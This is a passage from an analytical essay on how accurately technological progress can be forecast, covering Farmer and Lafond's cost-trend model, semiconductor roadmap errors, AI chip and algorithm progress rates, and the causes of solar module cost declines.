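With independent shocks, the model predicted average squared errors about half as large as the real ones. Farmer and Lafond then allowed part of each shock to recur the following year:

y_t − y_{t−1} = μ + v_t + θv_{t−1}

Here v_t is the new shock, and θ is the share of last year's shock that arrives again this year. With θ = 0.63, a new shock of 0.10 adds another 0.063 a year later. If σ_v is the standard deviation of the new shocks, the variance of the forecast error becomes

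σ_v² × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

The volatility of the yearly changes is now σ_v√(1 + θ²). When a three-year forecast is based on five yearly changes, persistence of 0.63 raises its typical error by about a quarter for a given volatility.

Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it matched the size of the errors, so that match is not independent evidence for the model. But this single value worked fairly well across forecast horizons from one to twenty years. Once rescaled, the errors from all the technologies and horizons also lay close to the predicted Student curve. To test whether chance could explain the remaining differences, Farmer and Lafond simulated the whole data set 10,000 times. With θ = 0.63, between 16% and 21% of the simulated data sets were further from the curve than the real one, depending on how distance was measured, compared with about 1% or less with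 θ = 0.25.

The lower value is the average Farmer and Lafond found by estimating persistence in each series separately. Yearly averaging could account for it, because averaging can make one shock look like two. A price that halves on 1 July appears in yearly averages as a fall of 25% followed by a fall of a third. Averaging a pure random walk this way produces persistence equivalent to a θ of about 0.27. Something else must explain the rest of the higher value, perhaps drifts that change over time. Farmer and Lafond also suspect that using one value for all technologies is a mistake.

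Older data also improved the forecasts. Errors shrank as the history grew from 4 to 16 yearly changes, by about as much as they would if the drift were constant. If drifts had often changed by large amounts, data from 15 years ago would have made the forecasts worse, and a short history would have worked better. Some of the series contain clear trend breaks, but these were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless.

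Progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at longer horizons. The bias was not statistically detectable in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, and there are far fewer data beyond that. Only nine of the technologies have records long enough to test a 20-year forecast.

The evidence on heavy tails is more limited. Farmer and Lafond simulated random walks with shocks drawn from Student distributions with three or seven degrees of freedom, then checked whether the average squared error grew as it did in the real data. Heavy-tailed shocks increased the errors mainly at short horizons, but the real errors were also too large at medium and long horizons, which persistent shocks explained better.

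This test compares average squared errors and does not count extreme ones. The comparison with the Student curve is not very sensitive to the tails either. Doubling the number of errors beyond four times the typical size would move the cumulative curve by less than one percentage point at each end. Estimating volatility from five points also gives the predicted curve heavy tails, which could hide moderately heavy tails in the shocks. The results are therefore good evidence that the size of ordinary errors is predictable, but weak evidence about one-in-a-thousand surprises.

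### Faster technologies are more volatile

Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also improved less steadily. Farmer and Lafond fitted two formulas to this pattern, where |μ| is the yearly fall in log cost:

σ = 0.02 + 0.76|μ|

σ = e^(−0.68) × |μ|^0.72

A straight-line fit between volatility and the rate of improvement accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility. A straight-line fit on logarithmic scales accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of volatility. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect in advance that faster-improving technologies would be more volatile. They suggest that investors may accept more risk for faster progress, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

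Combining several inputs could produce a similar relationship between drift and volatility. Suppose technologies improve faster when they draw on more sources of progress, each with the same drift and volatility. With n independent sources, drift is proportional to n and volatility to √n, so volatility rises as the 0.5 power of drift. If all the sources move together, the power is 1. The fitted power of 0.72 (standard error 0.06) lies between the two, which is consistent with partly correlated sources. But nobody has counted the sources in these technologies, and other mechanisms could produce the same power.

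The formulas give a rough idea of how volatile AI algorithms might be. Genewein and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, which is a drift of about 1.1. At that drift, the linear formula gives a volatility of 0.86 and the power formula gives 0.54, both above the 0.4 in the previous section's invented example. At Tadepalli's lower estimate of 2.5× a year, the formulas give 0.72 and 0.48.

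The table converts volatilities into typical errors for a three-year forecast based on five yearly changes. A typical error is one standard deviation, so under a normal distribution about two-thirds of outcomes fall within it. An error of 2× means the outcome is double or half the forecast.

| | Drift (fall per year) | Volatility | Error, independent shocks | Error, persistence of 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
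| Styrene | 0.07 | 0.05 | 1.12× | 1.15× |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.7× | 1.9× |
| DRAM memory chips | 0.45 | 0.38 | 2.3× | 2.8× |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 6.2× | 9.5× |
| AI algorithms, power formula | 1.1 | 0.54 | 3.3× | 4.4× |
| AI algorithms, linear formula | 1.1 | 0.86 | 6.5× | 10× |

Threefold progress each year gives a 27-fold gain over three years. With independent shocks, the linear formula gives a typical range of about 4-fold to 175-fold, and the power formula gives 8-fold to 89-fold. The expected 27-fold gain would typically arrive one to two years early or late.

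The AI rows extrapolate beyond the fastest technology in the data, DNA sequencing, which had a drift of 0.84. Only four other technologies, all computer or electronic hardware, had drifts above 0.15, so these five largely determine what the formulas predict for fast technologies. Both formulas also underestimate the volatility of DNA sequencing, predicting 0.66 and 0.45 against an actual 0.83. A sudden fall in the cost of sequencing contributed to its actual volatility.

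The drift for AI algorithms is poorly known. Whitfill and colleagues inferred it from the growing length of the tasks that AI models can complete. They subtracted the growth that additional computing would explain and attributed the rest to algorithms. Their estimate is 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval from about 2× to 37×. Estimates like this average over several years, so they can't show how much progress varies from year to year. A forecaster would need a consistent yearly series to replace the borrowed volatility with a measured one.

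### Products made of many parts

If composite technologies were harder to forecast, products assembled from many parts might have a high ratio of volatility to drift. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the ratio is about 0.6 for hard disk drives and cars, 1.1 for black-and-white televisions, 1.2 for Danish wind turbines and 2 for electric ranges. For the 39 improving chemicals and metals, the median ratio is about 1, and the range is from 0.6 for acrylic fibre to roughly 4 for primary aluminium.

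The two groups overlap heavily and suggest no clear difference, but five products are too few for a test. The line between the groups is debatable, since a chemical plant has many parts and the price of its product depends on raw materials. The data also measure different things. The car series tracks performance instead of cost, and the television prices don't account for large improvements in quality. Slow improvement raises the ratio even when volatility is low. Electric ranges have the highest ratio of the five products but a volatility of only 0.04.

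### Does knowing production help?

A forecaster might do better with information about what drives costs down, and one candidate is experience. Under Wright's law, or the experience curve, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Under the generalised version of Moore's law, the method Farmer and Lafond tested, cost instead falls by a roughly constant percentage each year.

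*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six such laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law performed best, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) repeated the hindcasts on 51 products, using nearly the same data as Farmer and Lafond. It gave the experience curve a considerable advantage by assuming that the forecaster knew future production exactly, but the curve still did only slightly better than a time trend. The two methods usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

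The reason is that production of most of these products grew at a fairly steady percentage rate. Let X be the yearly change in the logarithm of cumulative production. In the experience-curve model, the error variance is

σ² × [τ + (sum of future X)² ÷ (sum of past X²)]

Here σ is the volatility of the cost changes that experience does not explain. If X has the same value r every year, the fraction becomes (τr)² ÷ (mr²) = τ²/m, the same as for a time trend. The experience curve can do better than a time trend only if production growth has varied enough to show how strongly cost responds to it.

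Cumulative production seldom varies that much, because adding up many years of output smooths out fluctuations. Lafond and colleagues show that the variance of growth in cumulative production is approximately the variance of production growth multiplied by tanh(g/2), where g is the average growth rate of production and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. For a product whose production grows 10% a year, the multiplier is about 0.05.

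Forecasters face the same difficulty when they ask whether AI algorithms improve with time or with the computing available for experiments, because the two explanations give different forecasts only when growth in computing changes. Economists face this problem with renewable energy, whose production cannot keep growing exponentially. Baumgärtner and Farmer still regard the choice between the two laws as an open question in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026).

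When a technology has several cost components, the forecaster also has to decide which experience reduces the cost of each one. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, compares models that make different assumptions about whether experience in one region or with one design reduces costs elsewhere, and whether it affects the cost of the machine's core differently from that of the surrounding plant. Defensible choices led to materially different forecasts even when the assumed learning rate was the same. Forecast errors from a single cost series do not include this uncertainty.

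### Statistical forecasts and experts

Experts know things that cost data don't show, such as which factories are being built or which designs have failed in the laboratory. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested whether this knowledge improved experts' forecasts. They collected past expert forecasts for six energy technologies, used Moore's and Wright's laws to generate statistical forecasts from past years, and compared both with actual costs in 2019.

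The statistical ranges contained the actual costs much more often than the experts' ranges, which tended to be too narrow. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary of the results by the Italian climate research centre CMCC, the statistical medians were also closer to the actual costs for five of the six technologies. Both approaches overestimated costs for five of the six.

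Six technologies over at most ten years make a small sample, and the cases were not independent. Meng and colleagues think policy and market changes across the energy sector probably made costs fall faster than expected. If so, the five misses in the same direction may largely reflect one shared shock. In *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, Baumgärtner (2025) notes more generally that correlated data contain less independent information than the number of observations suggests.

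Expert forecasts can become outdated within a few years. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that costs fell far faster between 2015 and 2020 than experts had predicted in 2015. When the researchers surveyed experts again in 2020, the new cost forecasts for 2050 were about 50% lower than the old ones. Experts can also be too optimistic. Forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for decades, according to Farmer and Lafond.

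Experts may be more useful when asked about a technology's characteristics. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's components are and how much each project has to customise them. Researchers then use the record of similar technologies to convert the ratings into learning rates. In a check on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrating solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

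AI experts have also made large errors. In 2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, to rise from 44% to 57.1%. It reached 67.5%. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2022 underestimated progress by more than the forecasters had. These comparisons included no statistical trend forecast, so they don't show whether extrapolating from past scores would have been more accurate.

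The energy results may not apply to AI. Baumgärtner considers statistical models suitable only when the quantity is clearly defined and has enough historical data. Algorithmic efficiency has a short record, and its measured value depends on the task and the size of the training run. Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues (2024), in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, also found that several energy forecasts were unreliable because they used selective data, arbitrary assumptions, or models fitted so closely to the past that they predicted the future badly.

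### What the cost histories leave out

Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 technologies that had not improved significantly, among them crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They judged improvement over each technology's entire record, which a forecaster partway through that record could not have seen. The 6,391 forecast errors therefore come from technologies that went on to improve, and leave out some cases where early progress later stopped or reversed.

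The filter also limits how volatile a technology in the sample can be. A series with 15 yearly changes passes the significance test only if its volatility is less than about 2.9 times its drift. The sample therefore largely excludes erratic technologies with slow average progress. Their absence makes the remaining technologies look more predictable and could affect the fitted link between speed and volatility.

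Lafond and colleagues warn that the sample was strongly biased even before filtering, because the database draws on published experience curves and researchers are more likely to publish a curve for a product that has one. Just over half of the 53 series have 15 or fewer years of data. But changes in quality and inconsistent price data add noise, so Farmer and Lafond expect that forecasts would be more accurate with better measurements.

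Yearly averages can also hide jumps. In natural logs, a price that halves on 1 July falls by 0.69 in a day, but its yearly average falls by 0.29 that year and 0.41 the next. A product's average cost can also decline smoothly while the best available performance improves in steps.

M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, looked for such steps in 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. They followed 29 measures of performance, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each, they defined the frontier as the best level that the top 1% of a year's products had reached so far, and counted a yearly gain of at least 26% as a substantial advance. They found that 77.8% of the episodes of substantial advance lasted a single year. On average, the first year supplied 79.3% of the total gain in three-year windows that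 began with an advance.

The second figure partly follows from the choice of windows. Each window starts with a large gain, so even a random walk would show more progress in the first year than in the next two years on average. The frontier also can't fall, by definition, so a single exceptional year produces a jump followed by a pause. Still, the results are a reason not to apply errors from average costs to the best available product. A long-run rate can be accurate even when most of the progress comes in a few separate years.

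M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to predict the advances. They extended the data to 204 measures and added information on the range of products for sale, competition between manufacturers and changes in the market. None of the added information made the forecasts better than those that used only the frontier's own history.

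## Processors: transistor counts kept rising while clock speed stalled

The previous section showed each product's cost history as a single curve. For processors, the semiconductor industry also published forecasts of the separate components, up to 15 years ahead. Some of these forecasts were close, but others, from the same documents and for the same chips, were too high by a factor of seven or more.

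### The components of processor speed

A processor works in step with a clock, an electrical signal that ticks billions of times a second. Its speed on one stream of instructions is

instructions per second = clock frequency × instructions per tick

A core is a complete processor, and one chip can hold several. If software can divide its work among them, the chip can multiply the performance of a single core by the number of cores.

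Transistors, the tiny switches inside a chip, affect all of these factors. Smaller ones switch faster, which allows a faster clock. More of them also fit in the same area, and designers can use the extra ones for memory, for circuits that finish more instructions per tick, or for more cores. Power limits all of this, because a chip overheats if it produces more heat than its cooling can remove.

The length of a clock tick is the delay of one basic circuit stage multiplied by the number of stages a signal passes through in that tick. In the 1990s, designers shortened the delay and also cut the number of stages by dividing the work into smaller steps. By 2001 they were reaching a practical limit of about 12 stages per tick, according to *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (Kahng, 2013), an insider's account of how the industry made its forecasts.

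### Dennard scaling and its end

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described how to make chips faster without making them hotter. Designers reduce the voltage and every dimension of a transistor by the same factor. Iwai (2009) sets out the arithmetic. A chip's switching power is proportional to f × N × C × V², where f is the clock frequency, N the number of transistors, C the capacitance of each (how much charge it takes to switch it) and V the voltage. The table shows what happens when transistor dimensions shrink to 0.7 times their previous size and the chip's area stays the same.

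| Change in one generation | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Number of transistors | 2.04× | 2.04× |
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7× | 0.7× |
| Voltage squared | 0.49× | 1× |
| Switching power | 1.0× | 2.04× |

As long as voltage kept falling, each generation brought twice as many transistors and a clock more than 40% faster for the same power. With a fixed voltage, the same increases in transistor count and clock speed double the power. To keep power constant, designers would have to slow the clock to 0.7 times the previous generation's speed or leave more of the chip idle.

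Supply voltage stopped falling because of leakage, the current that passes through a transistor when it is off. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, which has to fall along with the supply voltage or the transistor becomes slow. But lowering the threshold increases leakage, roughly tenfold for each tenth of a volt. By the mid-2000s leakage was a large part of total power, so the supply voltage stayed near one volt. Chips were also close to the limits of affordable cooling, so clock speeds stalled.

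### The clock forecasts

American chip companies began writing a common roadmap in 1992, and associations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined them in 1998. The 2001 edition of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS) contains targets up to 2016. The *Executive Summary* of the 2005 ITRS extends them to 2020, and the *Executive Summary* of the 2007 ITRS revises them sharply. Their clock forecasts, in gigahertz (GHz, billions of ticks a second), were:

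| Edition | 2005 | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 19.3 | 28.8 |
| 2005 | 5.2 | 9.3 | 15.1 | 23.0 | 39.7 |
| 2007 | – | 4.7 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 9.2 |

Young (2005), in *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors*, gives Intel's actual clock speed as 2.0 GHz in 2001 and 3.8 GHz in 2005. In 2016, a leading Intel desktop chip, the Core i7-6700K, reached 4.2 GHz. Against that chip, the 2001 forecast for 2016 was too high by a factor of 6.8 (an error of 1.92 in natural logarithms) and the 2005 forecast by a factor of 9.4 (2.25). The roadmap figures describe the fastest circuits on a chip, which can run faster than the advertised clock, and IBM sold mainframe processors that ran at 5 GHz or more, but neither fact explains more than a small part of the gap.

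Short-range forecasts had been accurate until then. The 1999 roadmap predicted 2.1 GHz for 2001, and Design & Reuse (2001) reported that manufacturers were reaching it. But the forecast for 2007 became less accurate as the year approached. The 2005 edition raised it from 6.7 to 9.3 GHz, and two years later the committee put the actual level at 4.7 GHz.

In 2001 the committee expected high-performance chips to run at 0.7 volts in 2007. In its 2005 tables it raised that figure to 1.1 volts, which means about 2.5 times as much energy per switch, because energy rises with the square of voltage. It also raised the clock speed by a factor of 1.38. Together these changes imply 3.4 times as much switching power as in the 2001 tables, yet the number of transistors was the same and the allowed power was 189 watts instead of 190. The forecasts for voltage, clock speed and power could all be correct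 only if far fewer transistors switched on each tick.

Different working groups supplied different parts of the roadmap. Between 1998 and 2001, the design group argued for a common platform for all the models so that people could check them against one another. Kahng notes that the software built for this was no longer maintained, and he was still calling for automated consistency checks in 2013.

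The committee did expect clock speed to rise only as fast as transistor speed, about 17% a year, once designers reached 12 stages per tick. But it missed the power limit, which turned out to be tighter. The 2007 edition included the power limit and cut expected growth to 8% a year, but its forecast for 2016 was still too high by a factor of 2.2. A forecaster who accounts for one component's limit may still be far too optimistic if another component reaches its limit first.

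These numbers were targets as well as forecasts. The 2001 edition marks in red the values that no known manufacturing method could reach, and warns readers not to treat every number as "on the road to sure implementation". According to Kahng, product clock speeds were already visibly flattening in 2007, but the design group felt that forecasting no growth would stall innovation that other products needed. To fit 8% growth within the power limit, the group assumed, without explanation, that transistors would switch 5% less often each year. Some of the roadmap's error therefore reflects ambition, so it is not directly comparable with the error of forecasts meant only to be accurate.

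Other people used the targets as forecasts anyway. The chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* in Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* combines measured speeds up to 1999 with roadmap values for 2001 to 2016 and labels both as data.

Simple extrapolation would have been even less accurate than the 2001 roadmap. In Young's figures, Intel's clock speed rose from 0.1 GHz in 1991 to 2.0 GHz in 2001, or 35% a year. Extending that trend to 2016 gives 179 GHz, an error of 3.75 in natural logarithms, about twice the roadmap's error.

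Farmer and Lafond's results can be used to estimate how unusual such a miss is. Their linear formula gives a volatility of about 0.25 for a curve growing at that rate. A 15-year forecast based on ten yearly changes then has a typical error of 1.5 with independent shocks, or 2.0 with persistent ones. The clock-speed forecast missed by about twice the typical error. The comparison is rough because they fitted the formula mostly to costs, but it suggests that a famous trend break can fall within the ordinary uncertainty of a long forecast.

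### Transistor counts and density

Moore's law is the best-known forecast in this field, but people have used the name for several growth rates. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. *Scaling* (2011) recounts that this implied about 65,000 components by 1975, when Moore changed the doubling time to two years. The 2001 roadmap describes Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months, but its processor tables assume a doubling every three years. Over 15 years, doubling every 18 months gives 1,024-fold growth, doubling every two years gives 181-fold, and doubling every three years gives 32-fold.

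The slow rate was the best guide to density. For high-performance processors, the 2001 edition forecast 283 million transistors per square centimetre in 2006 and 2,854 million in 2016. Intel's dual-core Itanium, released in 2006, had about 1.7 billion transistors. Fischer (2005) gives its dimensions as 21.5 by 27.7 millimetres, so its density was about 285 million per square centimetre, almost exactly the forecast. The close match was partly luck, because much of the chip was memory, which packs more tightly than other circuits.

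By 2016 the density forecast was too high, but by much less than the clock speed forecast. Intel's largest Xeon server chips that year had 7.2 billion transistors on 456 square millimetres, or about 1,580 million per square centimetre. The forecast was 1.8 times as high, an error of 0.59 in natural logarithms. Nvidia's P100, an AI chip from the same year, had about 2,510 million per square centimetre, so the forecast was only 14% too high for that chip. Doubling every two years from the same starting point would have given about 16,000 million per square centimetre, six to ten times the density of these chips.

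The 2001 edition's forecast of transistors per chip was closer still for the Xeon. Its figure of 8.8 billion for 2016 was only 23% too high because Intel made up for lower density with a larger chip. Kahng describes the same substitution in 2013. The roadmap's model remained accurate for the total number of transistors, but recent server chips had grown to about 530 square millimetres, twice the area in the model. A forecaster who checked only the count would have missed the slowdown in density.

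Forecasts for memory chips were less accurate. According to the National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics*, the 1994 roadmap projected a memory chip holding 64 billion bits by 2010. The 2001 edition put volume production of such a chip in 2016, and the 2005 edition moved it beyond 2020. Part of the delay came from the design of the memory cell. In 2001 the committee expected engineers to halve the cell's area relative to the smallest printable feature, but by 2005 it expected them to reduce it by only a quarter.

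### Replacing clock speed with more cores

Designers switched to multiple cores because slower cores can do more work for the same power. A slower clock allows a lower voltage, and if both fall by 20%, power falls to 0.8 × 0.8², or 51% of its original level. Two such cores use about as much power as the original processor and can do 1.6 times as much work. Naffziger (2006) warned chip designers that raising the voltage to reach a target frequency increases power quadratically, on top of the increase from the higher frequency itself.

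The gain depends on the software. If a fraction p of a program's work can run in parallel on n cores, its speed-up is

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/n)

By Amdahl's law, a program runs faster on two cores at 80% of the original clock speed than on one core at full speed only if more than 40% of its work can run in parallel. A program that can use only one core runs 20% slower.

The same formula shows what the clock error meant for users. The 2001 roadmap implied a 17-fold rise in clock speed by 2016, while Intel's clocks rose 2.1-fold. Suppose a forecaster had used the 17-fold figure to predict how much faster programs would run, and chips gained 16 cores instead. The largest server chips of 2016 had more cores than that, but at lower clock speeds. If the work done per tick stays the same, the results are:

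| Share of work that can run in parallel | Actual speed-up | Error of the 17-fold forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1× | 8.1× too high |
| 50% | 4.0× | 4.3× too high |
| 95% | 19× | 1.1× too low |
| 100% | 34× | 2.0× too low |

The same forecast is therefore badly wrong for one program and nearly right for another. In reality, instructions per tick also improved, which reduces the errors in the first two rows, but those gains did not restore the old rate of improvement for programs that use a single core. The total arithmetic a chip can do kept growing quickly, and users whose work divides easily benefited most.

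### Specialised chips and shorter numbers

By the 2000s designers had more transistors than they could power at once. Kahng reproduces a 2001 projection that the share of a chip's logic that could be on at the same time would fall to 2–6% by about 2012. Specialised circuits suit these conditions because they do a particular job with less energy and can stay off the rest of the time.

AI is unusually well suited to such circuits because most of a neural network's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be split into many independent pieces. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which have thousands of simple arithmetic units, were already good at this. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores to its GPUs, which are circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one operation.

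Neural networks also tolerate rounding. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) explains that shorter number formats reduce circuit area, delay and power, but also reduce accuracy. Before the rise of AI, the dominant format was 32 bits per number, with 64 bits for scientific work. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) reports that 16 bits is now the default for training AI models and 8 bits for running them. The survey also notes that chips designed around a single task remain uncommon because most buyers need the same hardware to run many different models.

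With these changes, AI chips have improved about as fast as ordinary processors did at their peak. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), the 16-bit performance of each year's fastest chip has grown 68.7% a year, slightly slower than Intel's desktop processors improved in the late 1990s. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from memory, has grown more slowly. Performance per unit of bandwidth grew 30.2% a year, which implies that bandwidth grew only about 30%. At those rates, arithmetic speed increases 187-fold in ten years and bandwidth 13-fold, so a program that spends its time waiting for data speeds up far less than one limited by arithmetic.

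### Where recent AI chip gains come from

Epoch AI's fitted trend puts growth in AI chip performance per dollar at 49% a year. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, or about 40% a year from end to end. The measure is bit-operations, which weights each operation by the length in bits of the numbers involved, so halving that length counts as progress only if the chip more than doubles its operations per second.

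Nvidia's GB300 has 200 times the performance of its P100, launched nine years earlier. Comparing their transistor counts gives a rough idea of how much of that gain came from smaller transistors. By Nvidia's published specifications, the GB300 has 208 billion transistors and the P100 has 15.3 billion, a factor of 13.6. The remaining factor of 14.7 is extra performance per transistor.

Smaller transistors explain only part of the increase in transistor count. The GB300 joins two pieces of silicon, each close to 858 square millimetres, the most that standard lithography equipment can print in one exposure. Its silicon area is about 2.8 times the P100's, and its transistor density is about 4.8 times as high. On a log scale, higher density accounts for about 30% of the 200-fold gain, more silicon for 20%, and better performance per transistor for the remaining half.

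Transistor counts contribute less to price-performance. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100, so a dollar buys only about 2.5 times as many transistors. That accounts for about a quarter of the 37-fold gain in performance per dollar, again on a log scale. The other three quarters come from more work per transistor, through tensor cores, short formats, faster clocks and other design changes. This split slightly understates the benefits of shrinking, since smaller transistors also switch faster and use less energy. Prices also include memory and Nvidia's profit margin. The GB300 draws about 1,400 watts, compared with the P100's 300. The 2007 roadmap had assumed a limit of 198 watts per processor through 2022, but AI developers were willing to pay for much more cooling.

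The apparent rate of progress depends heavily on the type of arithmetic:

| GB300 compared with P100 | Performance | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in each chip's shortest format | about 800× | about 150× |
| Bit-operations | about 200× | 37× |
| Standard 32-bit operations | about 8× | about 1.5× |
| 64-bit operations | about 0.25× | about 0.05× |

Scientific software that needs 64-bit numbers would run more slowly on the newer chip, because Nvidia used most of the chip's area for shorter number formats. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks GPU performance on 32-bit numbers only, which makes chips comparable over time but leaves out much of the improvement AI developers get from shorter formats.

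Some of these gains are also hard to repeat. The P100's shortest number format has 16 bits and the GB300's has four, so shorter numbers account for a factor of four in the 800-fold rise in operations. Four bits can be halved only twice more, to a single bit.

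## Solar power: forecasts for the module and for the whole system

The solar industry calls a panel a module and prices it in dollars per watt of output in full sunlight. A working installation also needs an inverter, which turns the module's direct current into the alternating current that the grid uses, as well as mounting frames, wiring, labour, permits and finance. The industry calls everything besides the module the balance of system. *Cost Dynamics of Clean Energy Technologies* reports that the price of the balance of system has also fallen, but more slowly than the module's. A forecaster can therefore predict the price of the module alone or of the whole system.

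### Why the system improved more slowly than the module

*Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025) gives an equation for the price of a home solar system that adds up the costs of the module, inverter, aluminium frame, wire, design, labour, permits and taxes, and includes a markup for the installer's overhead and profit. Most of these costs add, unlike the inputs to effective compute, so the total falls at the average of the components' rates of decline, weighted by their current shares of the cost.

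Suppose the module and the rest of the system each cost $50. The module gets 15% cheaper every year and the rest gets 5% cheaper, so the total falls by 10% in the first year. After twelve years the module costs $7 and the rest costs $27. The module's share has dropped from 50% to 21%, and the total is now falling by only about 7% a year, although each component is still getting cheaper at the same rate. Extending the first year's 10% decline would give a total of $28 instead of $34. So when the total is a sum of costs, forecasting each component separately can improve the forecast even if the forecaster knows only the past trends.

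The real figures show a similar shift. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA, 2025) puts the average cost of building a large solar plant in 2024 at $691 per kilowatt. pv magazine reports that this was 87% less than in 2010, and that IRENA attributes 60% of the fall to modules and inverters. The fall in those two components alone equals 52% of the 2010 cost, so they must have made up at least that much of it. The other costs made up at most 48%, and they fell by at least 73%.

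By the end of 2024 modules sold for about $0.08 a watt, or $80 per kilowatt, according to ITRPV (2026), the solar industry's annual technology roadmap. At that price, free modules would have cut IRENA's average plant cost by only 12%. Modules' actual share of the cost was probably higher, because many developers paid more, having bought earlier or in countries with import tariffs.

Some of the savings in the rest of the system came from better modules. A more efficient module produces more power from the same area, so installers mount and wire fewer modules for each kilowatt. MIT News' *To improve solar and other clean energy tech, look beyond hardware* describes research showing that module efficiency doubled between 1980 and 2017, which cut system costs by 17%. About 40% of that saving came from lower "soft costs", which cover system design and installation.

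Better permitting, design and installation practices contributed only 10–15% of the total decline in solar system costs since 1980. Soft costs now typically make up 35–64% of the cost of a system. Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanisms of hardware and soft technology evolution*, explain that companies trade hardware globally, so an improvement in one country lowers costs in others, while better local procedures seldom spread. Germany's soft costs are about half of America's. A forecast for one country has to account for these differences, which a single forecast for "solar systems" averages over.

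Interest rates add uncertainty to the price of solar electricity, even for a forecaster who gets every equipment price right, because the owner pays for most of a solar plant before it produces anything. Repaying $691 over 25 years costs $49 a year at 5% interest and $76 a year at 10%. That 55% increase is far larger than the saving would be if modules were free.

### The changing causes of cheaper modules

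The module is itself a composite. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, estimated that the cost of making one fell from $29.07 a watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. They modelled it as

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (power per module × yield)

Yield is the share of production that passes inspection. Factory costs include labour, electricity and equipment. In the model, these costs per module fall by about 17% each time the factory doubles in size.

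To divide the credit, Kavlak and colleagues multiplied each variable's change in logarithms by the costs it affects, using a kind of average of each cost's starting and final values. For example, module efficiency rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001, a change of 0.49. It affects all three costs, whose averages add up to $12.3 a watt. Efficiency therefore accounts for about $6 of the $25 decline, or 24%. The full results were:

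| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cost of other materials | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Silicon used | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Yield | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

In the first period, efficiency was the largest cause and factory size one of the smallest. After 2001, factory size contributed three times as much as efficiency. A typical factory produced 1 megawatt of modules a year in 1980, 13 in 2001 and 1,000 by 2012. Despite this change in causes, costs fell by about 9% a year in the first period and 11% in the second. A forecaster in 2001 who looked only at the largest past cause might have expected a slowdown.

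The last column understates the importance of larger factories because it measures shares of the decline in dollars, and $25 of the $28 decline happened before 2001. On a logarithmic scale, larger factories and better efficiency each account for about 19% of the decline over the whole period.

Kavlak and colleagues suggest that costs may have fallen fairly steadily because the decline had many causes. This would fit the way independent errors partly cancel when added together, but the causes were not independent. Larger factories and much private research depended on a growing market, which governments supported through subsidies and purchasing rules. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that such policies caused roughly 60% of the decline, assuming that private companies produced half of the gains from research. They attribute 59% of the decline to research of all kinds, 22% to economies of scale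 and 7% to learning through routine production. These categories rely on judgement. For example, Kavlak and colleagues divided the savings on materials other than silicon equally between research and scale.

A shortage of one input could also interrupt the trend. Until the mid-2000s, module makers mostly used silicon wafers that chip companies had rejected. Around 2006 their demand for silicon overtook the chip industry's, and silicon prices surged until producers built more capacity. The table barely shows this episode because its dates fall before and after the surge. A forecaster who started from a year during the surge would have seen a much less steady trend.

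### Checking the 2013 forecast

Farmer and Lafond used their random-walk model to forecast module prices up to 2030. They started from $0.82 a watt in 2013 and estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. They set θ, the persistence of shocks, to 0.63, as in their hindcasts.

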